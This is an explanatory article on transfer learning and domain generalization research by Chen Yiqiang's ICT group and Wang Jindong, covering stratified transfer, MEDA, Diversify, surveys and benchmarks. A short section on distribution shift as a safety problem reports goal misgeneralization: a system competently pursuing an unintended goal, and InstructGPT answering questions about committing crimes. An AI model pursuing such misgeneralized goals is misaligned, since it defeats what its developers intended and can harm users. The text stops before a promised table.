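# Transfer learning and generalization research in Chen Yiqiang's group at the Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences

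## Who are the researchers, and what problem do they work on?

Chen Yiqiang (Yiqiang Chen in print) is a Chinese computer scientist. His group at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, works on machine learning for wearable sensors and health care. Much of that research addresses the loss of accuracy that occurs when a model is used with people, devices or hospitals other than those that supplied its training data. Chen has worked on this problem since at least 2011, for much of that time with his former doctoral student Wang Jindong (Jindong Wang in print), who now teaches in the United States.

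An early example comes from human activity recognition, the task of using sensor readings to work out what a person is doing. In *Cross-People Mobile-Phone Based Activity Recognition*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues wanted a phone to tell patients whether they were following the exercise their doctor had ordered. The phone had to use accelerometer readings to distinguish staying still, walking, running and going up or down stairs. They reported that a model trained on one person often gave inaccurate results on another.

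Moving the sensor to a different part of the same body also makes a model less accurate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Stratified Transfer Learning for Cross-domain Activity Recognition*, using public recordings of eight people performing 19 activities with sensors on the torso, arms and legs. They cut the signals into five-second windows and computed 81 summary features for each body position, such as the mean, the range and the dominant frequencies. They compressed these with principal component analysis, a standard technique that does not adjust for the change of position, and then trained a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. Trained on the right arm, this model labelled 59.9% of left-arm windows correctly but only 38.9% of torso windows, compared with about 5% for random guessing. The people and activities were the same, and only the sensor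 position had changed. In a second dataset, with four activities, the gap was smaller. A model trained on the right upper arm scored 76.1% on the left upper arm and 68.0% on the back.

The model did worst on new people. Wang and colleagues trained it on torso readings from one dataset and tested it on torso readings from another, keeping only walking, sitting, lying and standing. The same simple model scored between 23.2% and 44.3% on the three pairings they report, where guessing among four equally common activities would score 25%. They attribute the drop to differences in build and movement between people. That is probably part of the cause, but each dataset also had its own sensors and recording procedure, and the experiment can't separate these causes. They also don't report accuracy on new data from the body position the model was trained on, so the results show that accuracy falls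 as the target becomes less like the source, but not how much is lost in total. Wang and colleagues left out the hardest combination, a different body part on a different person, because every method did poorly there and they saw little practical use for it.

Labelled data can't always be collected everywhere they are needed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-position Activity Recognition with Stratified Transfer Learning*, give the example of a patient with small vessel disease, a brain disorder closely tied to movement. A doctor wants to know what the patient's arm is doing. Covering the whole body in sensors would make the patient move unnaturally, so in practice there are labels for the torso or the leg, but the arm readings are unlabelled.

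### The vocabulary

A *domain* is a set of data drawn from one distribution, such as one person's sensor readings or one hospital's scans. In the example above, the leg is a *source domain*, which has labels, and the arm is the *target domain*, where the model has to work. *Distribution shift* is the difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

Let $x$ stand for the features of one five-second window and $y$ for the activity. The marginal distribution $P(x)$ describes how often each kind of reading occurs, and the conditional distribution $Q(y|x)$ gives the probability of each activity for a given reading. $P$ can change between body parts because a torso swings less than a wrist and so produces different readings. $Q$ can change because the same burst of quick motion might mean running when it comes from a leg and scrubbing a pan when it comes from a wrist. Ordinary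 machine learning assumes that neither distribution changes, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that both change between body parts while the list of activities and the kinds of feature stay fixed.

*Transfer learning* is the broad term for using what a model learned on a source domain or task to improve its performance on a related target. It allows training on a few labelled target examples if they are available. *Domain adaptation* usually lets the model train on readings from the target domain but not their labels. A wearable that adapts to a new owner this way needs some of the owner's data first, but nobody has to label it. *Domain generalization* allows no target data. The model trains on one or more source domains and then has to work on a person or hospital that wasn't in the training data. The baseline for domain generalization is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which means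 pooling all the source data and training as usual.

These rules are easy to break because researchers need the target's labels to score a method. If they also use those labels to choose its settings, the score depends on information that would not be available in real use. Wang and colleagues say they used target labels only for testing. They also say they searched some parameters for optimal performance, but they don't say which data guided the search.

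A common tool in both adaptation and generalization is the *alignment loss*, a training penalty that grows with the statistical distance between two domains' features. The model learns to classify the source data and, at the same time, to represent the two domains so that they look alike. One such distance, which the group uses often, is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$D(\mathcal{D}_s,\mathcal{D}_t)=\left\|\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\phi(x_i^s)-\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\phi(x_j^t)\right\|_{\mathcal{H}}^{2}$$

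Here $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target windows, and $\phi$ maps each window into a kernel space $\mathcal{H}$, which has many more dimensions, so that a difference between averages there can reflect differences of shape and spread in the original data. The formula averages each domain in that space and squares the distance between the two averages. It needs no target labels, so domain adaptation methods can use it. CORAL (correlation alignment) instead compares the domains' covariances, which measure how the features vary together. In domain generalization there is no target to compare with, so a method can only align its source domains with one another, on the assumption that the next domain will resemble them.

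Chen and colleagues criticize earlier methods for measuring one global distance between domains without accounting for which samples belong together. That distance may be small even when the classes are mismatched. For example, walking data from the leg may be aligned with cycling data from the arm, which would make the labels wrong. Chen's group instead compares the domains class by class, using guessed labels for the target domain because its true labels are missing.

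### Chen, Wang and their institutions

Chen received his doctorate from ICT in 2003. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Yiqiang Chen 0001*, lists his affiliation as a Beijing key laboratory for mobile computing. His papers with Wang give its full name, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Mobile Computing and Pervasive Device, and also list ICT. Pervasive computing means computing built into phones, watches, rooms and other everyday things. According to X-MOL's *陈益强*, a copy of his CV with entries up to 2019, Chen was a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology for part of 2004, then helped run ICT's Shanghai branch until 2007. He became deputy director of ICT's pervasive computing research centre in 2007 and its director in 2013.

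Before Chen worked on health, his patents and papers covered animating faces from speech, synthesizing sign language and locating people indoors from Wi-Fi signals, according to his CV. Wi-Fi positioning has its own shift problem because signal strengths change over time. He came to health through work on sensors. The CV lists a 2015 paper on detecting stroke from patterns of motion and a 2017 system for measuring the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and dblp adds a 2023 paper on tracking the progress of Parkinson's across separate data holders. Other titles on dblp deal with sleep stages, blood pressure, the grading of eye disease in diabetics, and signs of mild cognitive impairment in the way people drag and drop. The Institute of Computing Technology's staff page for Chen's co-author Jiang Xinlong, *蒋鑫龙*, also lists a wearable system concerned with how people with autism perceive social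 distance. In nearly all of this work, the eventual user is a patient whose data was not used to train the model.

Wang finished his doctorate at ICT in 2019. According to Microsoft, he had visited the Hong Kong group of Qiang Yang, a well-known transfer learning researcher, in 2018. He was a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, from 2019 to 2024, and has been an assistant professor at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, since January 2025. The William & Mary page *Jindong Wang* lists transfer learning, large language models and AI for the social sciences among his interests.

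Wang's move to Microsoft affects which work can be credited to Chen's group. The 2018 papers on body position date from Wang's student years at ICT. Wang is first author of the conference paper, and Chen is first and corresponding author of the extended version. Chen led the work on FedHealth, a framework for training a shared health model without collecting users' raw data, from ICT after Wang had joined Microsoft. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* has nine authors listed on dblp, with Wang first and Chen seventh. Most of them worked at Microsoft, so calling the survey a product of Chen's group would give ICT too much credit. Wang and Chen kept publishing together after the move, often with a younger researcher as first author, and dblp lists joint papers as late as 2024.

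Wang's one formal link to AI safety is his membership in a network run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI. *Prof Jindong Wang is recruiting fully funded PhD students Fall 2026*, a notice to applicants, describes him as an "affiliated faculty member" of the institute. The institute lists him under "Faculty members" in its *AI Existential Safety Community*, a directory of outside academics that professors apply to join. His entry gives William & Mary as his employer, so he does not hold a post at the institute.

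Jindong Wang writes on his Future of Life Institute profile page that he had thought he understood current AI models but was wrong, because he finds it extremely difficult to know why large language models generalize or fail to. He therefore turned to understanding and evaluating them. Where the form requires an example of research related to existential safety, he gives DyVal, a method for testing the reasoning of language models. He does not mention the work on wearables.

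### Shift as a safety problem

The main papers from Chen's group discuss accuracy, privacy and personalization (fitting a shared model to one user). AI safety researchers worry about distribution shift for a different reason. Developers test a system in the situations they can arrange before release, but the system then encounters others. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of efforts to make AI systems act as people intend, devotes a section to distribution shift because a system that pursues the intended goals on its training distribution may stop doing so in deployment.

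*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise lists shift as a common cause of misalignment and describes two ways it can arise. In the first, training data is incomplete, and a model can learn a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Models trained on wearable data could have this problem. In the second, a model changes the environment it operates in. A recommender system influences what people choose, those choices become the next round of training data, and the shift can grow with each round. Chen and Wang's experiments on body position use fixed recordings, so they can't show this second effect.

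Safety researchers also distinguish several failures that are all called poor robustness. The arm-to-torso failure is a *natural shift*, meaning that the new readings differ without anyone having arranged it. In an *adversarial attack*, someone searches for inputs that the model will get wrong, such as a small change to the accelerometer signal that makes a fall register as sitting down. Average accuracy over new wearers is a sensible measure of robustness to natural shifts but a poor guide to robustness against attacks, because an attacker needs only one input that works.

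In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a robustness failure in which a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. It can happen even when the designers specified the task correctly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with *capability misgeneralization*, in which the system becomes incompetent outside its training distribution. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. The same paper relays a conjecture that this happened because the model had learned a goal slightly different from the intended one.

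An activity classifier that labels walking as "standing" on data from a new torso is an example of lost capability. It assigns a label to each window of sensor data and has no plan to carry out. *AI Alignment*, however, focuses more on systems that pursue harmful goals than on systems that pursue good goals badly.

Researchers are much less certain how often goals misgeneralize than how often accuracy drops. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found that distribution shift was very widely documented but that the evidence for goal misgeneralization was weak. There were examples, but nobody could show conclusively that the systems had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The review also argues, somewhat reassuringly, that developers are unlikely to release a system whose goals and abilities go wrong together.

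The distinction matters in practice for methods like Chen and Wang's, which aim to keep a model competent in new settings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. If the scoring part is systematically biased, better predictions in unfamiliar settings make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

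## How do the group's methods make a model work on a new person or device?

The method depends on what data Chen's group has from the new person or device. If it has unlabelled readings, the group guesses their labels and uses the guesses to align the new data with the old, one activity at a time. If it has no readings, the group looks for hidden variety in the training data and trains the model to ignore it.

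### Stratified transfer learning

Stratified transfer learning, a 2018 method by Wang and colleagues, is designed for moves from one body position to another. It first trains three ordinary classifiers on the labelled source data: a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest. Each classifier predicts an activity for every target window. If a majority agree, their prediction becomes the window's *pseudo-label* and the window becomes a "candidate". Windows without a majority are "residuals" and stay unlabelled for now. The group chose a vote because the gap between body parts is large and a single weak classifier may not handle it well.

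The method then groups the source windows by their true labels and the candidates by their pseudo-labels, and measures MMD separately for each activity:

$$D_{\text{class}}=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left\|\bar\phi_s^{(c)}-\bar\phi_t^{(c)}\right\|_{\mathcal{H}}^{2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of activities, and $\bar\phi_s^{(c)}$ and $\bar\phi_t^{(c)}$ are the kernel-space averages of the source and target windows for activity $c$. The method computes a transformation of the data that makes this sum small. A constraint preserves the overall spread of the data, because otherwise the method could make the sum zero by mapping every window to the same point.

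The last step is a second annotation. A classifier trained on the transformed source data relabels the candidates. Another classifier, trained on the relabelled candidates, then labels the residuals. These labels replace the original votes, and the method repeats the alignment and annotation. Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds.

They tested it on OPPORTUNITY (four people, four activities), PAMAP2 (nine people, 18 activities) and the UCI DSADS dataset described earlier (eight people, 19 activities). The table shows the averages of their reported accuracies, in per cent. The best competing method overall was the geodesic flow kernel, an earlier transfer method that aligns whole domains.

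| Move | Tasks | No adaptation | Geodesic flow kernel | Stratified transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar body part, same people | 4 | 66.9 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| Different body part, same people | 4 | 50.2 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Torso to torso, different people | 3 | 33.4 | 31.7 | 44.5 |
| All | 11 | 51.7 | 53.7 | 61.4 |

The "improvement of 7.68%" in the abstract is in percentage points, since it is the difference between stratified transfer and the geodesic flow kernel in the bottom row. Stratified transfer's gain over no adaptation is larger, at 9.7 points.

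Transfer between dissimilar body positions remained hard. On DSADS, stratified transfer raised accuracy from 59.9% to 71.0% when moving from the right arm to the left, but only from 38.9% to 45.6% from the right arm to the torso. In one OPPORTUNITY task, from the lower right arm to the back, adaptation reduced accuracy, an effect called *negative transfer*. The unadapted model scored 59.1%, stratified transfer 56.9%, and the three other transfer methods between 47.7% and 55.4%. The largest gains over the geodesic flow kernel came on new people, but even there the model mislabelled most windows in two of the three pairings, although it had only four activities to choose from.

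In their extended version, Chen and colleagues choose the source body part first to try to avoid bad pairings. They average the class-by-class distance between the target and each available body part, then transfer from the closest one. This can only help if one of the labelled positions is reasonably close to the target.

How well transfer works also depends on the type of activity. Wang and colleagues got their best results on OPPORTUNITY's middle-level actions, such as closing something, and their worst on high-level ones such as "coffee time". Coffee time depends on objects and surroundings that a motion sensor doesn't record, and aligning data from two body parts can't supply that information.

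### Weighing overall shift against within-class shift

Stratified transfer only compares matching activities. Sometimes the whole distribution has moved, and aligning it as a whole may matter more. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Distribution Adaptation for Transfer Learning*, describe a 2017 method that combines both distances:

$$D=(1-\mu)\left\|\bar\phi_s-\bar\phi_t\right\|_{\mathcal{H}}^{2}+\mu\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left\|\bar\phi_s^{(c)}-\bar\phi_t^{(c)}\right\|_{\mathcal{H}}^{2}$$

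The first term is the ordinary MMD between the two domains, and the second is the class-by-class distance, again with guessed target labels. The factor $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\mu=0$ the method aligns only the overall distributions, as the older method transfer component analysis does. At $\mu=0.5$ it gives the two terms equal weight, as joint distribution adaptation does.

On 16 image recognition tasks, balanced adaptation averaged 55.56%, compared with 53.18% for joint distribution adaptation. Wang and colleagues had no way to estimate $\mu$, so they tried eleven values from 0 to 1. They don't say which data they used to choose the value for each reported score. Their score exactly equals that of transfer component analysis on three tasks and that of joint distribution adaptation on two others, as one would expect if they had kept the best of the eleven scores on the target. A developer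 without target labels couldn't do that, so the 2.4-point gain is probably optimistic. Wang and colleagues recommend cross-validation for real use, but ordinary cross-validation would need the missing labels.

*Visual Domain Adaptation with Manifold Embedded Distribution Alignment* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2018) introduced MEDA, the group's attempt to calculate $\mu$ from the data. MEDA first reuses the geodesic flow kernel to change the features. It summarizes each domain as a subspace and combines the features from all the subspaces along the shortest path between the two domains' subspaces. It then fits a classifier to label the source data correctly, keep the weighted distance small and give similar scores to neighbouring points.

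To estimate $\mu$, MEDA trains a linear classifier to tell source items from target items. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance between the domains is

$$d=2(1-2\epsilon)$$

An error of 0.5 means that the classifier is guessing, so the distance is 0. A perfect classifier gives a distance of 2. MEDA calculates this once for all the data ($d_M$) and once for each class ($d_c$), then sets

$$\hat\mu=1-\frac{d_M}{d_M+\sum_{c=1}^{C}d_c}$$

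Suppose there are two equally common activities, walking and sitting. The classifier separates old data from new with an error of 0.30 overall, 0.20 on walking alone and 0.30 on sitting alone. The distances are then 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, and

$$\hat\mu=1-\frac{0.8}{0.8+1.2+0.8}\approx0.71$$

MEDA would put a weight of 0.71 on the within-class distances and 0.29 on the overall distance. It recalculates the weight $\hat\mu$ in every round because the pseudo-labels change.

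If the $C$ classes are equally common, the formula can't give a $\hat\mu$ below $C/(C+1)$, leaving aside sampling error and imperfect training. This minimum is 0.67 for two classes and 0.91 for ten. It exists because the best separator for a single class, such as walking, does at least as well on that class as the best separator for all classes together, so the class distances must average at least $d_M$. Yet Wang and colleagues say $\mu$ should approach 0 when the domains are very different, and in their own search the best values on three tasks were 0.2, 0 and 1.

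The estimate still came within 0.7 points of the best fixed value on five of six tasks and beat it by 5.2 points on the sixth. This is probably because $\mu$ often mattered little once MEDA had changed the features. Across all eleven values of $\mu$, accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point or less on four of the six tasks where the researchers measured it. Changing the features sometimes mattered far more, and on one task it raised mean accuracy from 33.5% to 54.0%.

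MEDA averaged 73.2% over 28 tasks, compared with 69.7% for the best competing method. All the tasks used images, such as product photographs, webcam pictures and handwritten digits. The results are evidence that the method works when the camera or handwriting changes, but the experiments didn't test whether it would help a new wearer.

### When the guessed labels are wrong

All three adaptation methods depend on pseudo-labels, so they can still match the wrong classes, which class-by-class alignment is meant to prevent. If the vote labels cycling windows as walking, alignment pulls them towards the source's walking data, and the next classifier is more likely to repeat the mistake. This risk is greatest when the source model does badly on the new data, which is also when adaptation is most needed. For example, the unadapted arm model mislabelled most torso windows, so many of the torso candidates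 start with the wrong label unless voting removes most of the errors.

To limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels, the group mainly leaves windows the voters disagree on out of the first alignment and refines the labels in rounds. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the rounds and levelled off in fewer than ten, even when they replaced the voters with a weaker nearest-neighbour classifier, so the errors didn't build up in the task they show. They also varied the share of target windows used as candidates, and stratified transfer beat two simpler methods with fewer than 40% of the windows. They present this as a test of how much the method relies on confident labels, but it varies the number of pseudo-labels without controlling how many are wrong.

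Refinement adds no new labels from the target, so it can leave a consistent early mistake uncorrected. *From Entanglement to Alignment* (2025), a paper from outside the group, warns that label noise tends to build up during training with pseudo-labels. It also argues against aligning all the features, because only some of them carry knowledge that transfers. For instance, a wrist's swing may help identify walking on either arm, but forcing the torso's features to match it could discard useful information.

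### Diversify: preparing for someone unseen

Domain generalization needs no data from the new user, but most of its methods require each training example to be labeled with its domain. Wearable data often lack useful domain labels, and a person's name isn't always a good label, because the same person can walk differently at different times.

In *Out-of-Distribution Representation Learning for Time Series Classification*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore search for the domains. Wang Lu did the work as an ICT researcher while interning at Microsoft Research Asia, and Chen is a co-author. Their method, Diversify, cuts the recordings into windows, assumes the windows come from $K$ hidden sub-domains, and then repeats three steps.

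1. It trains the feature extractor to predict the activity and the sub-domain together. With six activities and three sub-domains, each window has one of 18 combined labels. In the first round every window has the same sub-domain label, so only the activities differ.
2. It sorts the windows into new sub-domains, placing each one with the nearest cluster centre and training the features to keep the clusters apart. At the same time, an adversarial penalty removes information about the activity. Without the penalty, one cluster might simply contain all the running.
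3. It trains the final classifier to recognize activities while a second network tries to identify the sub-domain. The training signal from this second network reaches the features with its sign reversed, so they change in whatever way makes the sub-domain harder to identify.

The second step looks for a "worst-case" split, in which the sub-domains differ as much as possible, and the third step makes the classifier insensitive to those differences. The hope is that a new person's movements will fall within the range of variation the classifier has learned to ignore. Diversify found more than one distribution in one person's walking data. Lu and colleagues don't know what these distributions mean physically and list this as a question for later work.

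They tested Diversify on seven datasets covering hand gestures, spoken commands, stress and human activity. They compared it with other methods, including ERM, CORAL and Mixup, which trains on blends of existing examples. The table gives average accuracies in per cent for the gesture and activity tests.

| What was new at test time | ERM | Best rival | Diversify |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making gestures | 67.4 | 75.8 (AdaRNN) | 77.1 |
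| People doing activities | 75.7 | 78.6 (Mixup) | 81.0 |
| Body position | 30.6 | 36.0 (Mixup) | 37.4 |
| Dataset | 33.3 | 41.2 (DANN) | 51.1 |
| Person, after training on only one | 50.2 | 55.9 (RSC) | 61.7 |

Diversify's advantage is largest when the whole dataset changes, which brings new people, devices and sensor positions at once. It is less than two percentage points for gestures and for a new body position, and about a point or less over one strong rival on spoken commands. In the body-position test, the model trained on four positions and mislabelled nearly two thirds of the windows of sensor data from the fifth, though it had 19 activities to choose from. Aligning the data from the known positions could reduce accuracy. CORAL, which does this, scored 25.4%, below ordinary training without alignment (ERM).

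The choice of $K$ makes the smaller margins hard to trust. Lu and colleagues state that they used the target only for testing, but also that they tuned $K$ between 2 and 10 "to record the best OOD (out-of-distribution) performance". If that performance was accuracy on the target, they tuned Diversify using target labels, which a deployed system wouldn't have. They tuned the competing methods too, so it is unclear how much this favoured Diversify. This tuning could plausibly account for a lead of one or two points, but less easily for a lead of ten.

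### Recognizing an activity the model has never seen

A new user may also do something that wasn't in the training data. If the data included no falls, an ordinary classifier has to label a fall as an activity it knows, such as running or standing. In *DIVERSIFY*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) extend the method to flag such cases. They left some classes out of training, then tested on new people, positions or datasets with those classes included.

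They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method correctly ranks a random pair of one known and one unknown example. Guessing gives 50%. They tried two warning signals, low confidence in the predicted class and the Mahalanobis distance of a window's features from those of the known classes. On new people in DSADS, Diversify reached 93.9% with the distance signal, compared with 73.6% for the best competing method using the same signal.

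On another activity dataset, USC-HAD, the choice of signal mattered much more than the training method. With the confidence signal, Diversify scored 37.5% and ordinary training (ERM) scored 15.5%. Both are worse than guessing, which means the models tended to assign higher confidence to unseen activities than to familiar ones. With the distance signal, the scores were 99.6% and 98.7%, so most of the improvement doesn't require Diversify.

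Diversify can also score well on average but badly for particular people. Lu and colleagues split the 15 wearers in a stress dataset into four groups and held out one group at a time. On the known classes, Diversify scored 75.0% on one group, compared with 55.5% for ERM, but on another it scored 48.8%, the lowest of the six methods. They suggest that the adversarial training it builds on may have failed on that group, or that their search missed a good value of $K$.

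The comparison is also weak because some rivals, including CORAL, need domain labels, and Lu and colleagues assigned these at random in these experiments. Random groups don't differ systematically, so an alignment loss has little to align. The results show that Diversify can work without domain labels, but they are a poor guide to how it would compare with a rival that had good labels.

### Mixed data, imbalanced data and recent work

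Data augmentation avoids the search for sub-domains. Mixup, which averages pairs of training examples and their labels, was the best competing method in two rows of the table above. *Semantic-Discriminative Mixup for Generalizable Sensor-based Cross-domain Activity Recognition* (2022), by Lu, Wang, Chen and others, adapts it to sensor data. An even blend of two recordings doesn't always mean half of each activity, so the method accounts for each activity's "semantic range" when mixing them. It also adds a large-margin loss, which pushes the classes further apart. The paper reports tests across people, datasets and positions. Lu and colleagues later criticized the method for still relying heavily on domain information, which Diversify doesn't need.

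Several later papers deal with class imbalance. Matching averages class by class can go wrong if an activity or disease grade is common in one domain and rare in the other. The balanced adaptation paper had already proposed a version that weighted each class by its frequency. This version raised accuracy from 28.9% to 31.1% on one imbalanced image task but lowered it by half a percentage point on a balanced task. Chen and colleagues did not address imbalance in their 2018 work on body positions because everyday activities supplied enough examples of every class.

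*Grade-Skewed Domain Adaptation via Asymmetric Bi-Classifier Discrepancy Minimization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2025) addresses the grading of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. A grading model loses accuracy on images from new centres, equipment vendors and users. Small lesions and an uneven spread of disease grades add to the difficulty. As the title indicates, the method reduces the discrepancy between two classifiers, which it treats asymmetrically.

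The group has also moved towards separating features instead of aligning all of them. dblp lists a 2025 paper by Ma, Chen and others on "domain-disentangled invariant representation learning for tailored predictions" (DDIR). Disentangling means separating the features specific to a domain from those that identify the class. This is close to what *From Entanglement to Alignment* calls for, since a model that separates out one wearer's specific features doesn't have to match them to another wearer's.

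## What do Wang Jindong's survey and open resources offer, and what did their benchmark find?

Wang has spent years collecting and explaining other people's methods as well as developing his own. His largest collection is "transferlearning", a repository he started around 2017 on the code-sharing site GitHub. The contents list on its front page, *Everything about Transfer Learning and Domain Adapation*, covers tutorials, papers, theory, code, datasets and theses. The repository gives students introductory explanations and researchers working code for rival methods.

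The *transferlearning* repository had 14,333 stars in late May 2026, according to SourcePulse, an index of open-source projects. A star is a bookmark, so the count measures interest better than use. Ecosyste.ms, another index, counted 12,488 stars in June 2024, so the repository gained about 80 a month over those two years, roughly half its earlier average.

Wang also wrote a free handbook in Chinese, 迁移学习简明手册 ("A Concise Handbook of Transfer Learning"). Its source text had about 2,500 stars in April 2026, according to SrcLog's *transferlearning-tutorial*. He and Chen wrote a textbook, 迁移学习导论 ("Introduction to Transfer Learning"). Its companion code had 282 stars in March 2025, according to RepositoryStats' *jindongwang / tlbook-code*, though that is a poor guide to how many people read the book.

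### The survey's map of the field

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* began as a six-page paper at IJCAI 2021, a large AI conference, and became a full journal article in 2023. It covers domain generalization, in which the model gets no data from its target domain, and sorts the methods into three classes by what they change (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021).

- **Data manipulation** changes the training examples. In domain randomization, for instance, developers who train a vision model in simulation vary the lighting, texture and position of objects, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation.
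- **Representation learning** changes the features, as alignment losses such as CORAL do.
- **Learning strategy** changes the training procedure. A method called MLDG repeatedly splits the source domains into two groups and updates the model so that what it learns from one group also helps on the other.

A method can belong to more than one class. Diversify, for example, removes domain information from the features, but its search for a worst-case split resembles work that the survey classifies as learning strategy. Wang and colleagues say that data manipulation still lacks a theoretical guarantee, while representation learning generally has theoretical support. They also note that adversarial training, which often helps when target data are available, had not significantly improved results in domain generalization.

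### What the error bound guarantees

The theoretical support comes from upper limits on a model's error in a new domain. For a classifier $h$ trained on $M$ source domains, the survey gives this one, from earlier work by Albuquerque and colleagues:

$$\epsilon^t(h)\le\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i^*\,\epsilon^i(h)+\frac{\gamma+\rho}{2}+\lambda$$

The left side is the error on the target. The sum on the right is the weighted average error on the sources, with weights $\pi_i^*$ that make the mixture of sources as similar to the target as possible. The distance between the target and this closest mixture is $\gamma$, and the largest distance between any two mixtures of the sources is $\rho$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the same type could achieve on the target and the closest mixture.

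Like the distance that MEDA estimates, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ usually run from 0 to 2.

Suppose a fall detector has a 5% error rate on its source wearers, with $\rho=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.02$. For a new wearer who resembles some mixture of the source wearers, with $\gamma=0.2$, the upper limit on the error rate is $0.05+0.3+0.02=0.37$, or 37%. For a wearer far from every mixture, with $\gamma=1.6$, it is $0.05+1.0+0.02=1.07$, or 107%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The detector might still work on this wearer, but we can't infer that from the theorem.

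A mixture here is a pool of examples from several sources, not an average of them. Pooling readings from 25-year-olds and 75-year-olds doesn't produce the gait of a 50-year-old, so a 50-year-old wearer's readings can be far from every mixture of the two groups, even though the wearer's age is between theirs.

A developer can't calculate $\gamma$ or $\lambda$ without target data. Aligning the source domains can reduce $\rho$, but it isn't guaranteed to reduce $\gamma$. If alignment removes features needed in the target domain, $\lambda$ can rise. This may be why CORAL did worse than ordinary training in the Diversify experiments on new body positions. The theorem also assumes that a given reading means the same thing in every domain, which Wang and Chen had rejected in their work on body positions.

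Another result in the survey assumes that source and target domains are drawn at random from one larger population of domains. Part of its upper limit on error shrinks only as the number of source domains grows, no matter how many examples each domain has. For wearables, this favours recording more people over recording the same people for longer.

### A second survey from the same year

Zhou, Liu and colleagues reviewed the same field at about the same time in *Domain Generalization* (2021), and both teams describe their survey as the first. Wang and colleagues say the other survey focuses on computer vision. Most of the datasets it lists are images or video, but it also covers speech, text, medical imaging and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Wang and colleagues include wearable sensors and time-series forecasting, and they supply their own code for comparing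 methods.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish average accuracy over the held-out domains from accuracy on the worst one. The choice of measure matters for medical uses because a model with a good average can still perform poorly on one hospital's patients.

### DeepDG and the choice of a model

Wang's survey is accompanied by DeepDG, code in the "transferlearning" repository that can run on a single machine. Wang and colleagues used it to compare seven methods on two image collections. PACS contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Office-Home has 65 kinds, shown as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photos. They trained each model, a ResNet-18 (a fairly small image network), on three styles and tested it on the fourth. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

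| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 81.2 | 62.9 |
| RSC | Masks the dominant features | 82.0 | 63.7 |
| CORAL | Aligns covariances | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| DANN | Hides the domain from a second network | 81.4 | 61.6 |
| Mixup | Blends training examples | 80.9 | 62.1 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to domains with high error | 80.6 | 62.7 |
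| ANDMask | Favours updates on which the domains agree | 79.9 | 61.6 |

RSC beats ERM by 0.8 points on both collections. Wang and colleagues call the improvement unremarkable but conclude that the results indicate the benefits of domain generalization. The table hardly supports that conclusion. They report no variation between repeated runs, and a different random starting point can easily move a score by a point. Even if all seven methods were equally good, chance would put another method ahead of ERM six times in seven. Still, RSC ranks at or near the top on both collections, which is mild evidence of a real advantage.

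The differences from ERM were also larger on individual image types than on average, and they went in both directions. RSC was 2.7 points better than ERM on art paintings but 1.2 points worse on sketches. CORAL gained 2.7 points on sketches and lost 2.9 on photos.

Training produces many versions of each model, with different settings and stopping points, and researchers must choose which one to test. Wang and colleagues set aside 20% of the source images and chose the version that did best on them. This is the usual rule and needs no target data, but it favours versions that are accurate on familiar styles. A version that relies on colour might do best on paintings and cartoons but fail on black-and-white sketches.

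Developers can instead hold back one whole source domain and use it to choose a model. This imitates the real problem more closely, but it leaves less variety in the training data, and the outcome depends heavily on which domain they hold back. It also requires at least two source domains. Choosing a model on target data usually gives the best scores but isn't an option in real use. For real applications, Wang and colleagues suggest repeating the split many times, with different parts of the source data serving as the unseen domain.

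### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

The doubt about specialised methods goes back to DomainBed, a set of image tests that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released in 2020. Zhou and colleagues report that specialised methods often performed about as well as ERM on these tests when both used larger networks and a thorough search for good settings.

Wang and colleagues didn't accept this as full evidence that domain generalization is useless in practice. They argued that the evaluation schemes might be inappropriate or the gaps between domains too small. As a counterexample, they cited person re-identification, which means finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. The gaps there are obvious, and they described the gains as dramatic. If they are right, specialised methods should also help in activity recognition, where a new body position or dataset causes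 large drops in performance.

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025) tested this in *HAROOD* with 16 methods on 11 tasks, training 88,320 networks. The tasks cover new people, body positions, datasets and time periods. For the time periods, the researchers cut the recordings into four consecutive parts and held out each in turn. They ran every method on a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, and on a transformer, which relates all parts of a signal to one another. They chose the settings once from source data alone and once with the target's labels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for ERM and six of the alternatives.

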